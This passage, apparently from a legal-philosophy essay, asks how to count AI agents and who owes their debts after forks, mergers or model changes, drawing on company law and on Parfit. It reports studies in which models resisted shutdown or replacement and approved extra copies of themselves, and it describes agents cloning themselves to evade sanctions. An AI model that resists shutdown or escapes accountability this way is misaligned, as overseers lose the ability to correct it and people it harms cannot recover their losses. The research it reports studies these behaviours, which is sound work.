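If the statute puts victims of false statements first, the buyer recovers the whole $50,000 from the deposit, and $10,000 remains for the supplier. Who pays the other $70,000 depends on whether the deposit caps liability, which the table doesn't specify. Leibo and colleagues compare such a deposit to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave to trade with, which capped the master's own liability. With such a cap, the supplier loses $70,000 even though the two branches hold $140,000 between them. Without it, Ines owes the balance, having approved the order. The cap matters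 far more to the supplier than whether the statute calls the agent a person.

### The bundle still needs a holder

A legislature can choose freely what goes in the bundle, but it has to attach the bundle to something. Orts notes that the law must recognise an entity before it can allocate rights to it. Kurki also sets limits, asking what it could mean to confer personhood on a sip of coffee he took one afternoon in June 2022. Many instances of an AI model, like that sip, end before anyone could sue them.

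Kurki's term "legal platform" gives part of an answer. A platform is a set of rights and duties under one name, and it can pass from one person to another, as when a vet sells her one-person company. If the agent's rights and duties formed a platform, they would belong to the registered name, as an A-corp's debts would, so the same gap would remain for unsigned acts such as the misdescription of the machine. A court would also need a rule to decide which branch keeps the name after a fork.

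Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent under sanction can clone itself and obtain fresh credentials, much as a "phoenix company" abandons its debts and reopens under another name, whereas people canneasily shed their faces and relationships. They sketch two kinds of register to prevent this. Under an individualist register, an agent counts as new if it starts from default settings, with its own keys and nothing carried over from an earlier agent's memory. A relational register records who created an agent, who supervises it and which organisation it belongs to, and a new agent inherits its creator's reputation. If Ines gave branch A fresh keys and a blank memory, the individualist register would list it as a new agent even though it holds $70,000 of the old one's money, while the relational register would show where it came from.

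A pragmatist can reply that nobody has to choose one grouping for every purpose. A court deciding how to compensate the buyer could treat both branches as one party, because both hold money that the old agent traded with. A regulator trying to stop the false descriptions might have to reach every instance with the same instructions, or even every instance of the same model, whoever runs it. A supplier deciding whether to give credit will care most about lineage. These groupings do not contradict one another, because none of them is a claim about what the agent really is.

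That position is coherent, but the supplier gives credit in March and needs to know then whose money backs the order. A judge who works out the answer in July, to suit the purpose of the lawsuit, is too late. Legislators would have to fix the groupings in advance, and a test of usefulness does not settle whose use to put first. Leibo and colleagues leave that to collective choice, through norms and institutions. Dewey described the old theories as "rationalizations" of the claims of some party to a struggle, and pragmatic arguments can serve the same purpose. A company with a million agents could lobby for a rule that every fork is a new party, on the ground that the rule is practical.

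## How many agents there are when many copies run

The three theories first differ on how many parties there are. In April, one of the 20 running instances of Ines's agent misdescribed a machine to a buyer, who lost $50,000. Someone could count one party besides Ines on her side of that sale, or 20, or none.

The number of agents can matter even when they share one owner and one bank account, and the buyer would collect from the same $100,000 either way. Suppose instance 3 had read the service record and learned that the machine's motor was worn out, while instance 7, which had never seen the record, told the buyer that the motor was new. If they were one party, that party had the correct information on file when it made a false statement. If they were two, instance 7 made an honest mistake and instance 3 said nothing. Courts have faced this problem with companies. In 1987 an American appeals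 court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. Other courts have refused to infer an intention to deceive by combining what different employees separately knew.

The number of agents also matters to a judge who wants to stop the false descriptions. An order against instance 7 has no effect if that instance has already shut down, while an order against all 20 also stops the other 19, which may have described their machines correctly.

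### Six ways to count

| Unit | Parties on Ines's side in April | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One, together with every other customer's agents on that model | Strangers become the same party |
| Instance | 20 | Many stop within minutes |
| Persona | One, or more if an instance slipped into another character | Other customers' agents may have the same character |
| Agent with its memory | One if the instances used a common store, up to 20 if they did not | The operator decides what goes into the store |
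| Swarm | One for each joint task | Members come and go |
| Registered account | One if Ines registered it, otherwise none | The number depends on paperwork |

Counting agents by their model weights doesn't work. If the buyer had also used an agent running on the same model as Ines's, the seller and the buyer would count as one party, and neither could have misled the other.

Philosophers have examined the other software units mainly to find out where a mind would be if an AI system had one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates in *Where is the Mind?* and accept that different purposes, including responsibility, may call for different answers. They explain that an instance can't be a particular piece of hardware, because data centres in New York and Texas may handle successive steps of one conversation, while a single chip serves many conversations at once. They favour the "virtual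 instance", meaning the model as it runs through one conversation, wherever the computing happens.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that hardly anything except the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, so the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward internal results from every earlier word. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found that it had settled on "rabbit" before starting the line. If an operator switched models in the middle of that line, the new model would compute its own internal results from the same words and might choose "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds in such a conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers counts one "thread", which continues when a different model takes over. Chalmers's unit suits a court better, because the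 buyer dealt with one seller in one conversation and could not have noticed a change of model.

Personas could raise or lower the count. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and Beckmann and Butlin argue that this activity tends to settle into a few stable regions, such as the helpful assistant or an "evil" character. On one view they consider, a conversation that drifts from one region to another contains two minds in succession. On another, all conversations in the assistant region belong to one mind, so Ines's 20 instances would share a mind with those of thousands of other customers.

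In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 had drifted away from its assistant character. They kept the transcript the same but altered the internal traces of the model's earlier replies, pushing them back towards the assistant. When asked who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, while the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. Two instances with identical written records can therefore go on to behave quite differently, and an investigator who reads only the records would miss the difference.

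Few courts would treat a person whose character changed as a different legal party. Beckmann and Butlin recall Phineas Gage, the American railway worker whose temperament changed after an iron rod passed through his skull. His friends said he was no longer Gage, but people usually treat him as one man throughout. Similarly, a salesman who turns from honest to reckless during the day still binds his employer.

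An agent with its own memory is closer to what people mean by "Ines's agent". Zhao and Zhao call it replication when several processes run from the same saved state, and they treat those processes as sharing one lineage. Forking, in their terms, creates a new identity with its own private memory. By that standard, Ines had one agent in April and two in May. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, would describe April differently. They hold that systems with the same self-related memories, beliefs and goals, playing the same roles, have the same self, but they count each running system separately when asking whose interests are at stake. They are writing about welfare, but the distinction is also useful for liability, because "the same agent" may mean any agent with the same design or the particular agent that owes a debt.

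The number of swarms depends on how Ines divided the work. If ten instances were buying bearings and ten were selling machines, there were two joint tasks and so two swarms. An instance that bought bearings at noon may have been selling machines by one o'clock.

### Locke, and a person who splits in two

The idea that memory makes someone the same person comes from John Locke, who in 1694 added a chapter on identity to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body with all the prince's memories, and held that the result would be the same person as the prince. Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that it is used to decide which actions people can fairly answer for. On his account, people are accountable for actions they can be conscious of having done.

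Thomas Reid objected to Locke's rule in the eighteenth century with the story of an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy. The officer still remembered the flogging. By that rule, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. Later philosophers answered by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits, which they call psychological continuity. On this view, the general is the boy. An agent whose latest notes no longer mention its first order is also still the same agent, as long as each day's notes built on those of the day before.

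If Locke's test were applied to software and excused an agent for what it had forgotten, operators would have a reason to delete its records. Locke thought courts were right to punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he had no memory of it, because they cannot tell real forgetting from pretended forgetting. With software, courts can tell the difference. Ines could delete the record of the sale and then prove from the files that none of her instances has any memory of it.

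The British philosopher Derek Parfit made a harder case famous in the 1970s and 1980s. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a different body. Parfit stipulates that both halves can support the man's memories and character, so two people wake up, each convinced that he is the original. They can't both be identical to him, because they aren't identical to each other. One may be in Paris while the other is in Leeds. Choosing one would be arbitrary, since they have equal claims. It would also be odd to say that the man has died, because he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and a second success shouldn't turn survival into death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity rather than identity, and the man is psychologically continuous with both people.

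In 1976 the American philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the importance of identity in survival. He argued that there were two persons all along, who shared their early years as two roads can share a stretch before they part. Anyone counting before the operation would count one person, just as someone crossing the shared stretch would count one road. Parfit objected that if one of the two dies soon after the operation, that person's earlier wish to survive goes unfulfilled, though everything worth wanting from survival has happened. Lewis replied that before the split the two cannot have separate wishes, only a shared wish that at least one of them survives.

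The same logic applies to software. Two branches that have come to differ cannot both be identical to the agent they came from, and if the copies were exact, nothing in them favours either one. But the case arises more often with software, and it can arise much later. Parfit's example needed an operation that no surgeon can perform, whereas *L3M* (2026), a design for running AI agents, lets an operator start a new agent from any point in an old one's log. On Lewis's view, the number of agents that ordered Ines's parts in March would then depend on whether she forks the agent in May, or on whether someone restores the March log years later. A supplier who has to decide about credit in March therefore cannot use this count.

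Software copies also rejoin. Suppose each of the 20 instances starts the morning with the same notes and adds its own to the common store at night. On Lewis's picture, they resemble a road that divides around a traffic island, which people still count as one road. The comparison is much less convincing if the instances stay apart for a year before anyone combines their notes, and his account doesn't specify how long they must be separated before we should count 20.

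Parfit's conclusion is more useful to a lawyer. If identity isn't what matters, a court can decide who should pay debts after a split without deciding which branch is the original. But a creditor can't simply adopt Parfit's account of what matters, because he was asking what a person facing division should hope for. Ines's buyer has no stake in anyone's survival and needs only someone who can pay.

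### Counting by shared goals

Arbel and colleagues want to count AI agents in a way that identifies whom the law can threaten with sanctions. They argue that the law needs "thick" identity as well as a link to a human principal. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Legal sanctions can influence such a unit because it will avoid conduct that would set back its goals.

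They explain why goals should decide the number with two stories about identical twins. In one, Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna. Betty will carry on regardless, so the law must treat them as two. In the other, each twin is content if either of them gets what she wants. Anna will now confess to Betty's wrongs so that Betty stays free, and may hand Betty her money before a court can seize it. The law must treat these twins as one and sanction both. (Arbel and colleagues cite a Brazilian court that ordered both identical twins to pay child support, because a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit it.)

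Applied to April, the test depends on what each instance was trying to bring about. If instance 7 was trying to get Ines's machines sold, no matter which instance sold them, it resembles the twins who share everything. If it was trying to make this sale itself, it resembles Betty. Philosophers call the second kind of goal indexical. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Two instances with identical weights and nearly identical instructions could have different kinds of goal, perhaps only because Ines wrote "sell this machine" to one and "make sure this machine gets sold" to the other.

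Shared goals can't be enough to make several members one agent. Two malaria charities may each be glad when the other succeeds, but nobody would fine both for a fraud by one. Something else has to join the members, such as common control or a habit of acting on each other's information. Arbel and colleagues take a relevant test from Locke, by which mental states belong to one thinker if they interact the way a single thinker's beliefs and desires do. The charities' beliefs and plans interact too little to pass this test, but twenty instances that read and write the same notes might pass.

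They list six difficulties with finding such units in practice, including copying, the gradual replacement of parts, short-lived instances and teams of mixed models. In a swarm, it is also rarely clear where one bundle of beliefs and desires ends and the next begins. Finally, nobody can reliably read goals from a model's weights, so an investigator has to infer them from conduct, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. The last difficulty is the most serious, because even a perfect definition is of little use to a court that cannot tell whether the facts satisfy it.

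Arbel and colleagues therefore propose that the law let A-corps settle the number of agents instead of trying to count them. An AI that controls an A-corp's money has reason to share access only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might spend the money on something else. A-corps that share access with the wrong AIs lose their money and disappear. In time, Arbel and colleagues argue, each A-corp will roughly match one coherent set of goals. This is a prediction about a market that does not yet exist, and it offers little to people harmed while A-corps whose AIs have conflicting goals are still in business.

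### What models do about their own copies

Counting agents would be easy if copies of a model shared goals simply because they were copies. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested something close to this with a game that economists use to measure cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and chooses how many to put in a common pot. The pot grows by 60 per cent and the players split it equally. With four players, each point contributed returns 0.4 points to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group in total. Four copies that cared only about their joint total would therefore contribute all their points in every round.

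In one of their studies, four copies of the same model played together for 50 games under each set of instructions. In half of the conditions the instructions revealed that the other players were the same model, and in the rest they mentioned only "another AI agent". Copies of Llama 4 that had received nothing but the rules ended up contributing almost nothing, whether or not they knew. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to put collective welfare first gave up to 2.5 points more per round when they knew. Copies of Llama 4 with instructions to maximise their own points gave less when they knew, and stopped cooperating sooner. Seven of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The game is a toy and the models date from 2025, but it does show that identical weights don't by themselves produce a common goal. (In two other studies the players were different models,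 and the researchers falsely told each that it faced itself. This also changed contributions, by up to four points.)

Another approach is to ask models whether their copies are also them. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) first asked five unmodified open-weight models whether a second deployment with the same weights, memory, objective and preferences was the model itself. Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were yes.

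Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to. One version learned that "I" meant its weights. Others learned that it meant a single running instance, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The training texts described when each kind of self begins and ends, and contained no wishes or value judgments. Hao and Ho next proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated system that would do the job equally well.

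| What the training text said "I" is | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Family of models | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The figure for families is low partly because many of those answers described the two deployments as parts of one self without saying that one was the other. The versions also differed in how often they approved extra copies. When Hao and Ho proposed one that would not help with the task, the untrained models approved it 15 per cent of the time, while the versions that had learned to see themselves as weights, a family, a goal or preferences did so between 42 and 53 per cent of the time.

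These were choices in invented scenarios, with no real copy or shutdown, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. Yoshizawa and Kanai cite a 2026 study by Raymond Douglas and colleagues, which also found that how people frame an AI's identity can influence its behaviour and self-reports. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments in which some models resisted being switched off, and resisted more when they had read that no other copy would ever run.

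A model's own answer is therefore poor evidence of how many parties there are, since a developer can change it with a small set of training texts. The training also changed what the models chose, which is a problem for counting agents by their goals. If those choices carry over to real work, 20 instances that each learned to identify with its own running process might count as 20 agents under the twins test, while 20 that learned to identify with a shared goal might count as one. The developer would then choose the number of defendants, much as an owner does by deciding how many companies to register.

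### What each theory counts

Under concession theory, the number of parties depends on registrations. If Ines had registered one company, there was one party in April, and if she had registered none, she was the only party. The number of registrations doesn't show what is running, so the court would still need a rule, like the one in the Bank of New England case, for deciding what the company knew.

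Aggregate theory usually counts the humans behind the agent, so there is one party, Ines, however many instances she runs. The buyer knows whom to sue without needing a log. But if a court attributes everything the instances do to Ines, it might also treat her as knowing whatever they read, and find that she lied because an instance had read a service record she had never opened. Counting the instances as the members instead gives 20 parties that can't own anything, and the one that spoke to the buyer may no longer exist.

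Under real-entity theory, each working structure is one agent. If the 20 instances shared notes, followed the same procedures and had some way of settling disagreements (a simple majority vote may not be enough), there was one agent. Without those links there may have been 20. Only this count, of the three, depends on how the software works, so it fits best with the aim of changing the software's conduct. It also takes the most work, because a judge has to examine the operator's files months later, and the operator may have arranged them with the lawsuit in mind.

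| Situation | Registrations | Humans behind the agent | Working structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 instances with common notes, one company, one owner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with no company | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 instances with separate notes, each with its own company, one owner | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| One company's agent after a fork into independent branches | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Three owners' registered agents, merged into one system with a common memory | 3 | 3 | 1 |

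All the counts are the same in the first row, which will often describe a small business that runs one agent through one company. A seller who wants to be easy to deal with can keep them the same by using one memory, one account and one registration. In the other rows, the buyer's rights may depend on which theory the judge holds.

A legislature could make the counts agree more often by refusing to register an agent whose instances share no memory, and by requiring a new registration after every fork. It would then have to define a fork. An instance that works alone for a year with its own customers probably should need its own registration, but one that works alone for an hour and then returns its notes to the shared memory probably shouldn't.

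## Which obligations survive a fork, a merger or a new model

When Ines forked her agent in May, it held $100,000 and two creditors claimed $130,000. Parfit's work on division suggests that a court can decide who pays without deciding which branch is the original. Company law has long worked this way, with rules for who owes the old debts when companies merge, sell their businesses or split in two. Ines's agent is not a company, so those rules do not apply to it, but a legislature that gave agents a similar status would probably start from them.

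### Mergers and sales

When two companies merge, the survivor owes whatever either of them owed. Delaware's corporation statute lets creditors enforce the old debts as if the survivor had incurred them. The same rule would work for two agents, but it can hurt the creditors of the financially stronger one. Suppose Ines's agent had merged in May with Omar's, which held $20,000 and owed $20,000. The merged agent would have held $120,000 and owed $150,000, enough to pay every creditor 80 per cent of what they were owed. Omar's creditors could have expected full payment the day before. European company law lets creditors ask for safeguards when a merger endangers their claims. American creditors rely mostly on their contracts, and banks often forbid a borrower to merge without the bank's consent.

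A company keeps its debts when its shares are sold, but a buyer of only its assets usually does not take them on. *Inheriting the wind* (Financier Worldwide, 2026) lists the American exceptions. The buyer has to pay if it agreed to, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer merely continues the seller's business, or if the sale was a fraud meant to escape the debts. In 1970, one court looked for a buyer that was "merely a new hat for the seller". Some states go further for injured people. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man who had fallen from a defective ladder could sue the company that had bought the ladder maker's factory and name, since the original maker had dissolved.

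The ordinary rule that a buyer of assets doesn't take on the seller's debts suits copied agents. If Ines sells Omar a copy of her agent's files for $5,000, her creditors lose nothing, because she still has the files and has gained $5,000. But a court could easily misapply the exception for buyers who continue the seller's business. Omar's copy has the same instructions, memory and way of dealing with customers, so it looks like a perfect continuation even though it took none of the money. Courts that apply this exception also consider whether the owners and managers are the same, which matters far more for copied software than whether the operations are the same.

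### Splitting a company by plan

In an ordinary spin-off, a parent company moves part of its business into a new company and gives the new company's shares to its own shareholders. The two companies can agree on which of them will pay the old debts, but Mihailis Diamantis's *Successor Identity* explains that a creditor who has not consented can still pursue the parent. This right is of little use if the money has gone to the new company.

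Some states let a company divide under a plan that transfers its debts as well as its assets, without the creditors' consent. Delaware has allowed this for LLCs since August 2018. The plan assigns each asset and debt to one of the resulting companies. Each company then owes only the debts assigned to it, but all of them are jointly liable for a debt if the plan leaves it out or a court finds that the allocation was a fraudulent transfer. The dividing company must name a contact who, for six years, will tell any creditor which company is now responsible for that creditor's claim. A similar rule would be useful for forked agents, since a supplier may not learn of a fork until the bill is overdue.

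Texas has a broader law that also covers ordinary corporations. It classes a division as a kind of merger, even though no companies combine. Property passes to the resulting companies without "any transfer or assignment having occurred", and each debt goes to the company the plan assigns it to.

Such a plan could give branch A of Ines's agent $70,000 and no debts, and leave branch B with $30,000 and all $130,000 of the debts. The creditors would get 23 per cent of what they claim, and branch A would owe them nothing, however much it later earned.

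### Transfers that defeat creditors

An English statute of 1571 let creditors challenge gifts that a debtor made to keep property from them. Most American states now have a version of a uniform act that gives creditors two main grounds for challenging a transfer. The first is that the debtor made it with intent to hinder, delay or defraud them. The second, which doesn't require intent, is that the debtor was insolvent and didn't get reasonably equivalent value in return.

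Ines's fork would fail on the second ground even if she had an honest reason for it. The agent owed $30,000 more than it held when it moved $70,000 to branch A, and it received nothing in return. The creditors could recover the $70,000 from branch A, which would give them $100,000 in all, or 77 per cent of what they are owed. They would generally have four years to sue but would first have to find branch A.

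A company that divides in Texas has a weak defence if it argues that no transfer took place. The statute expressly rules out a transfer, but the same code also preserves creditors' rights under existing law. Lawyers can still argue the point at length.

### The Texas two-step

The Texas law is best known for a manoeuvre called the "Texas two-step". A solvent company facing many lawsuits first divides, leaving one company with the lawsuits and the other with most of the business. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits while it tries to settle them all in a single proceeding. Georgia-Pacific, an American maker of paper and building products, was the first to do this, in 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *'Two-Step' Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices* (2026).

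Georgia-Pacific faced claims from people made ill by asbestos. According to Ward and Smith's *The Fourth Circuit's 2025 Bankruptcy Decisions*, it put those liabilities into a new company, Bestwall, and kept most of its operating assets, but it also promised to fund Bestwall's bankruptcy and any trust for the claimants. The main difference from the plan for Ines's agent is that the plan includes no such promise. If branch A had promised to cover whatever branch B could not pay, the creditors could eventually collect the full $130,000. But they might wait a long time, given that Bestwall has been in bankruptcy since 2017.

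American appeals courts disagree about whether a solvent company may use bankruptcy like this. In 2023, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ordered the dismissal of a bankruptcy filed by LTL, a company Johnson & Johnson had created to hold claims over its talc products. The court held that LTL had not filed in good faith because Johnson & Johnson had promised it so much money that it was not in financial distress. LTL filed again about two hours after the dismissal, with a smaller promise of funding, and a judge dismissed that case too.

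The Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, has been more receptive. In 2025, it held that federal courts have jurisdiction over the bankruptcy of a solvent debtor such as Bestwall. The ruling was narrow, and Bestwall itself stressed, in opposing Supreme Court review, that the majority had declined to judge the two-step as a technique (HSF Kramer, 2026). The Supreme Court refused to hear the claimants' challenge on 1 June 2026 (Archer, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Challenge To 'Texas Two-Step' Ch. 11*). In August, a bankruptcy judge denied the claimants' request for an independent trustee to take over the case, which they had hoped would speed up a settlement (Weston, 2026, *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn*).

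A second case may settle more. DBMP took over the asbestos claims against CertainTeed, another maker of building products. In February 2026, the Fourth Circuit left the halt on the claimants' lawsuits in place. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* interprets the decision as confirming that solvent companies can handle mass asbestos claims through bankruptcy in that circuit. The claimants have since petitioned the Supreme Court. On the day they filed, the bankruptcy judge, Ashley Austin Edwards, called for a trial on whether the division was a fraudulent transfer, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*. As its title indicates, a promise of funding can count as value given in exchange for the assets. Law360 was still covering the petition on 12 November 2026, in *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets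 Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step*.

For an agent's creditors, the delay may be worse than the legal uncertainty. Asbestos claimants have a committee with experienced lawyers and a large company's promise to pay, but the buyer who lost $50,000 on Ines's machine has neither.

### The European default

Under the European Union directive on the division of public companies, a debt goes first to the company named in the division plan. If that company does not pay, the other companies that received assets are jointly and severally liable, so the creditor can collect the whole unpaid amount from any of them. Member states may cap the liability of each of these other companies at the net assets it received. They may also drop joint liability if a court supervises the division and a majority of creditors by number, holding three-quarters of the claims by value, agree. For cross-border divisions,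 a later directive makes the cap compulsory and measures the assets on the day the division takes effect.

If the plan fails to allocate a debt, all the recipients are jointly liable for it, again with an optional cap. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in a case about pollution by the Italian group SNIA, which had earlier split off its medical-device business. The court held that the companies' joint liability can extend to clean-up costs that nobody had established or measured at the time of the division, as long as the conduct that caused them came before it. The buyer of Ines's machine might need that ruling, because if nobody discovered the false description until July, a plan drawn up in May would not have mentioned the claim.

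The rules give very different results for Ines's creditors by the end of June, when branch A holds $110,000 and branch B holds $30,000:

| Rule | Creditors collect | Share of $130,000 | Branch A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan leaves all debts with branch B | $30,000 | 23% | $110,000 |
| Branch A is liable up to the $70,000 it received | $100,000 | 77% | $40,000 |
| Both branches are liable in full | $130,000 | 100% | $10,000 |

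With the cap, the supplier would get about $61,500 of its $80,000 and the buyer about $38,500 of the $50,000, if they shared the money in proportion to their claims.

The cap gives the creditors what they could have collected on the day of the fork, so in that sense the fork does them no harm. But if Ines had not forked the agent, the $40,000 that branch A earned in June would have gone into the same account, and the creditors would have been paid in full. With the cap, she keeps a branch with $40,000 in it while her creditors are short by $30,000. It is hard to see why the law should allow that when one person owns both branches. The cap makes more sense if an outsider has since bought branch A, because the outsider may have paid for its prospects without knowing about the machine.

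### Partners who come and go

Partnership law offers a test of aggregate theory, because for most of the twentieth century American law largely treated a partnership as the sum of its partners. Under the Uniform Partnership Act of 1914, a partnership dissolved when a partner left, even if the others continued the business without interruption.

In *Fairway Development v. Title Insurance Company of Minnesota* (1985), three partners had bought insurance against defects in their title to some land. Two of them later sold their shares to the third partner and a newcomer. A federal court in Ohio held that the new firm could not enforce the policy, because the insurer had contracted only with the old partnership, which had dissolved.

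Even when American law followed the aggregate view, a firm that changed members could lose its insurance but still owed its debts. Under the 1914 act, creditors of the old firm became creditors of the firm that continued the business, and a partner who left still owed what he had owed before.

The revised act of 1997, which most states have adopted, treats a partnership as an entity distinct from its partners. A partner can leave without dissolving it, and its contracts continue. The partners must still pay any debts the firm cannot, although a creditor must usually pursue the firm's property first. The reform adopted the entity view of continuity but kept the aggregate rule that the partners are ultimately liable.

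The old act would be unworkable if an agent's instances were its partners. Ines's agent would have dissolved whenever one of its 20 instances stopped, perhaps several times a day, and anyone who had given it a warranty could have raised the insurer's argument from the Fairway case. If Ines is the only member, the fork dissolves nothing, because she is still the member in both branches.

### Punishment and the defect that caused the wrong

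Compensation can come from anyone who holds the money, but a fine is supposed to punish whoever did wrong. American criminal law largely ignores this difference for companies. According to Diamantis, any company that emerges from a merger or spin-off is liable for its predecessors' crimes, whatever has changed since. Contracts between the companies do not bind prosecutors. By one account Diamantis cites, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen tried to persuade prosecutors to let it spin off its Houston office, where staff had shredded documents about the energy company Enron, and charge only that office, but they refused.

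Diamantis proposes that a jury first identify the feature of the old company that caused the crime or let it happen, such as ruthless sales quotas or a missing check on payments, and then ask which successors, if any, inherited it. Only those successors would face punishment. *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* (Diamantis, 2019) states this as a theory of identity, under which a company is the same criminal as before only if it still has the shortcoming that led to the crime.

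His example is Fells Wargo, a thinly disguised Wells Fargo, whose staff opened false accounts because managers threatened to fire anyone who missed a quota. After the discovery, the bank sells its wealth-management division, changes its name and forces out its chief executive. The renamed bank would still be liable, since neither a new name nor a new chief executive is likely to change the sales culture. The buyer of the wealth-management division would not be liable if the quotas had never applied there.

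Diamantis argues that this would give companies a reason to find and repair their faults when they reorganise. At present, a company that investigates itself is more likely to be caught and has no legal right to leniency for repairing what it finds. He also appeals to ordinary intuitions, citing an experiment in which people read about a fictional school in Nazi Germany. They were more likely to call it a different school after it stopped teaching Nazi ideology than after a change of administrators. This gives his view some support, but the study concerned schools, and people's judgments about identity may not match their judgments about fines.

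The proposal covers only punitive sanctions such as fines, not restitution to victims or civil debts. Diamantis would therefore leave the $50,000 loss and the $80,000 bill to the rules on successors and transfers, no matter how thoroughly anyone had repaired the agent.

Suppose a regulator wants to fine Ines's agent for the false description of the machine. Who pays would depend on why the instance said what it did:

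| Where the defect lay | Branch A | Branch B in May | Branch B after its new model in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights: the model tends to invent reassuring details | Has it | Has it | Free of it, if the new model lacks the tendency |
| In the memory: a stored note wrongly lists reconditioned motors as new | Does not have it | Has it | Still has it |

If the defect was in the weights, both branches inherited it in May. By July only branch A would still have it, assuming Ines had left that branch's model alone. The fine would fall on branch A, which has no memory of the sale and may never sell a machine. This is odd but follows from the theory, since branch A would probably mislead buyers too if someone gave it a sales job. An order to replace its model would do more good than a fine.

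If the defect was in the memory, branch B alone would pay, and it has only $30,000. A $20,000 fine would leave $10,000 for the supplier and the buyer unless their claims came first. American liquidation law generally puts ordinary creditors ahead of fines, and any law on forked agents would need the same rule.

The defect could also come from Ines. If she had written "close the sale whatever it takes" into the agent's instructions, each branch would have inherited whatever she left in its copy, and she could restore the line if it were removed. The test would then point to her rather than to the software.

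The cause may be easier to find in an agent than in a bank, because an investigator can rerun the old model with and without the suspect note, whereas nobody can rerun a bank's culture with one manager removed. This only works if someone has kept the old weights, memory and instructions. The developer may have withdrawn the model by then, and Ines has no reason to keep evidence against herself unless the law requires it.

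### Does a new model end liability?

Under all the rules above, including the 1914 partnership act, replacing the model does not cancel a debt. A company that replaced its entire staff would still owe its suppliers, and the supplier of Ines's parts extended credit to whoever held the account, not to a particular set of weights.

Whether punishment should survive a change of model is harder to decide. Under Diamantis's test, a new model would end liability if the old weights caused the wrong and the new ones lack the fault. But Ines changed models in minutes, while a reformed bank has spent years changing its habits. She could run a reckless model until a regulator noticed, then replace it and claim that the offender no longer exists.

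Diamantis considers companies that try the same trick and argues that it would work only once. A company that had truly reformed would no longer be inclined to commit the crime, and one that kept planning such escapes would still have the defect. By the same reasoning, if Ines chooses an aggressive model each time, the defect is in her rather than the model. Changing the weights does not fix it, and she should be penalized.

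He also suggests that identity could come in degrees. His example is a bank that broke reporting rules because its training was poor, its branches did not share information, and its compliance staff did not take money laundering seriously. If the bank fixed two of the three faults, the successor might bear about a third of the punishment. Similarly, if both the weights and the notes had contributed to the false description, replacing the AI model in branch B might reduce a fine but not eliminate it.

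Under a US Justice Department policy announced in 2023, a company that buys another and reports a crime it finds there can normally expect no prosecution if it reports within 180 days of the closing, according to Financier Worldwide. It must also cooperate, fix the problem within a year and give up the gains. The policy concerns crimes committed before the purchase, but it suggests a way to deal with easy model swaps. An operator who promptly reported the misdescription, repaid the gain and changed the model would deserve leniency, while one who changed the model only after a regulator contacted them would not.

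### The fork rule each theory favours

Under concession theory, a fork does not affect debts until the state records it. A registered company would still owe both creditors, and the state could decide whether to allow a formal division and on what terms. The European terms would suit agents better than a plan that binds creditors without asking them, because forks are easy to arrange.

Under aggregate theory, the fork hardly matters, because Ines is the debtor before and after it. If she sold branch A, that would be an asset sale, which her creditors could challenge if the price was too low.

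On real-entity theory, the debts should follow the working structure. Only branch B kept the memory of both deals, so it is most naturally seen as the old agent and branch A as a new one, which leaves the creditors with $30,000. If Ines had copied everything into both branches, both would have an equal claim to be the old agent, and both should owe the full amount. She could therefore choose the result by deciding what to put in one file. The rules against fraudulent transfers would limit the damage by making branch A return its $70,000, but those rules concern the money and apply regardless of which branch is the real agent.

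### Cheap forks and innocent branches

Forking is even easier than registering thousands of A-corps, because it requires no filing. Ines could quickly divide branch A's $70,000 among 700 branches of $100 each. If each branch's liability were capped, the creditors' $70,000 would become 700 separate claims, each too small to justify a lawsuit. Full joint liability helps less than it seems to, because a creditor with a $130,000 judgment against a branch holding $100 can still collect only $100 from it.

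A rule about who owes the debts cannot by itself stop an indebted agent from moving its money to a new branch. The law would have to act before the money moves, for instance by letting a bank release the funds only after the agent's creditors have had notice and time to object. Alternatively, the money could stay in one account, and each branch could spend from it but not withdraw a share for itself.

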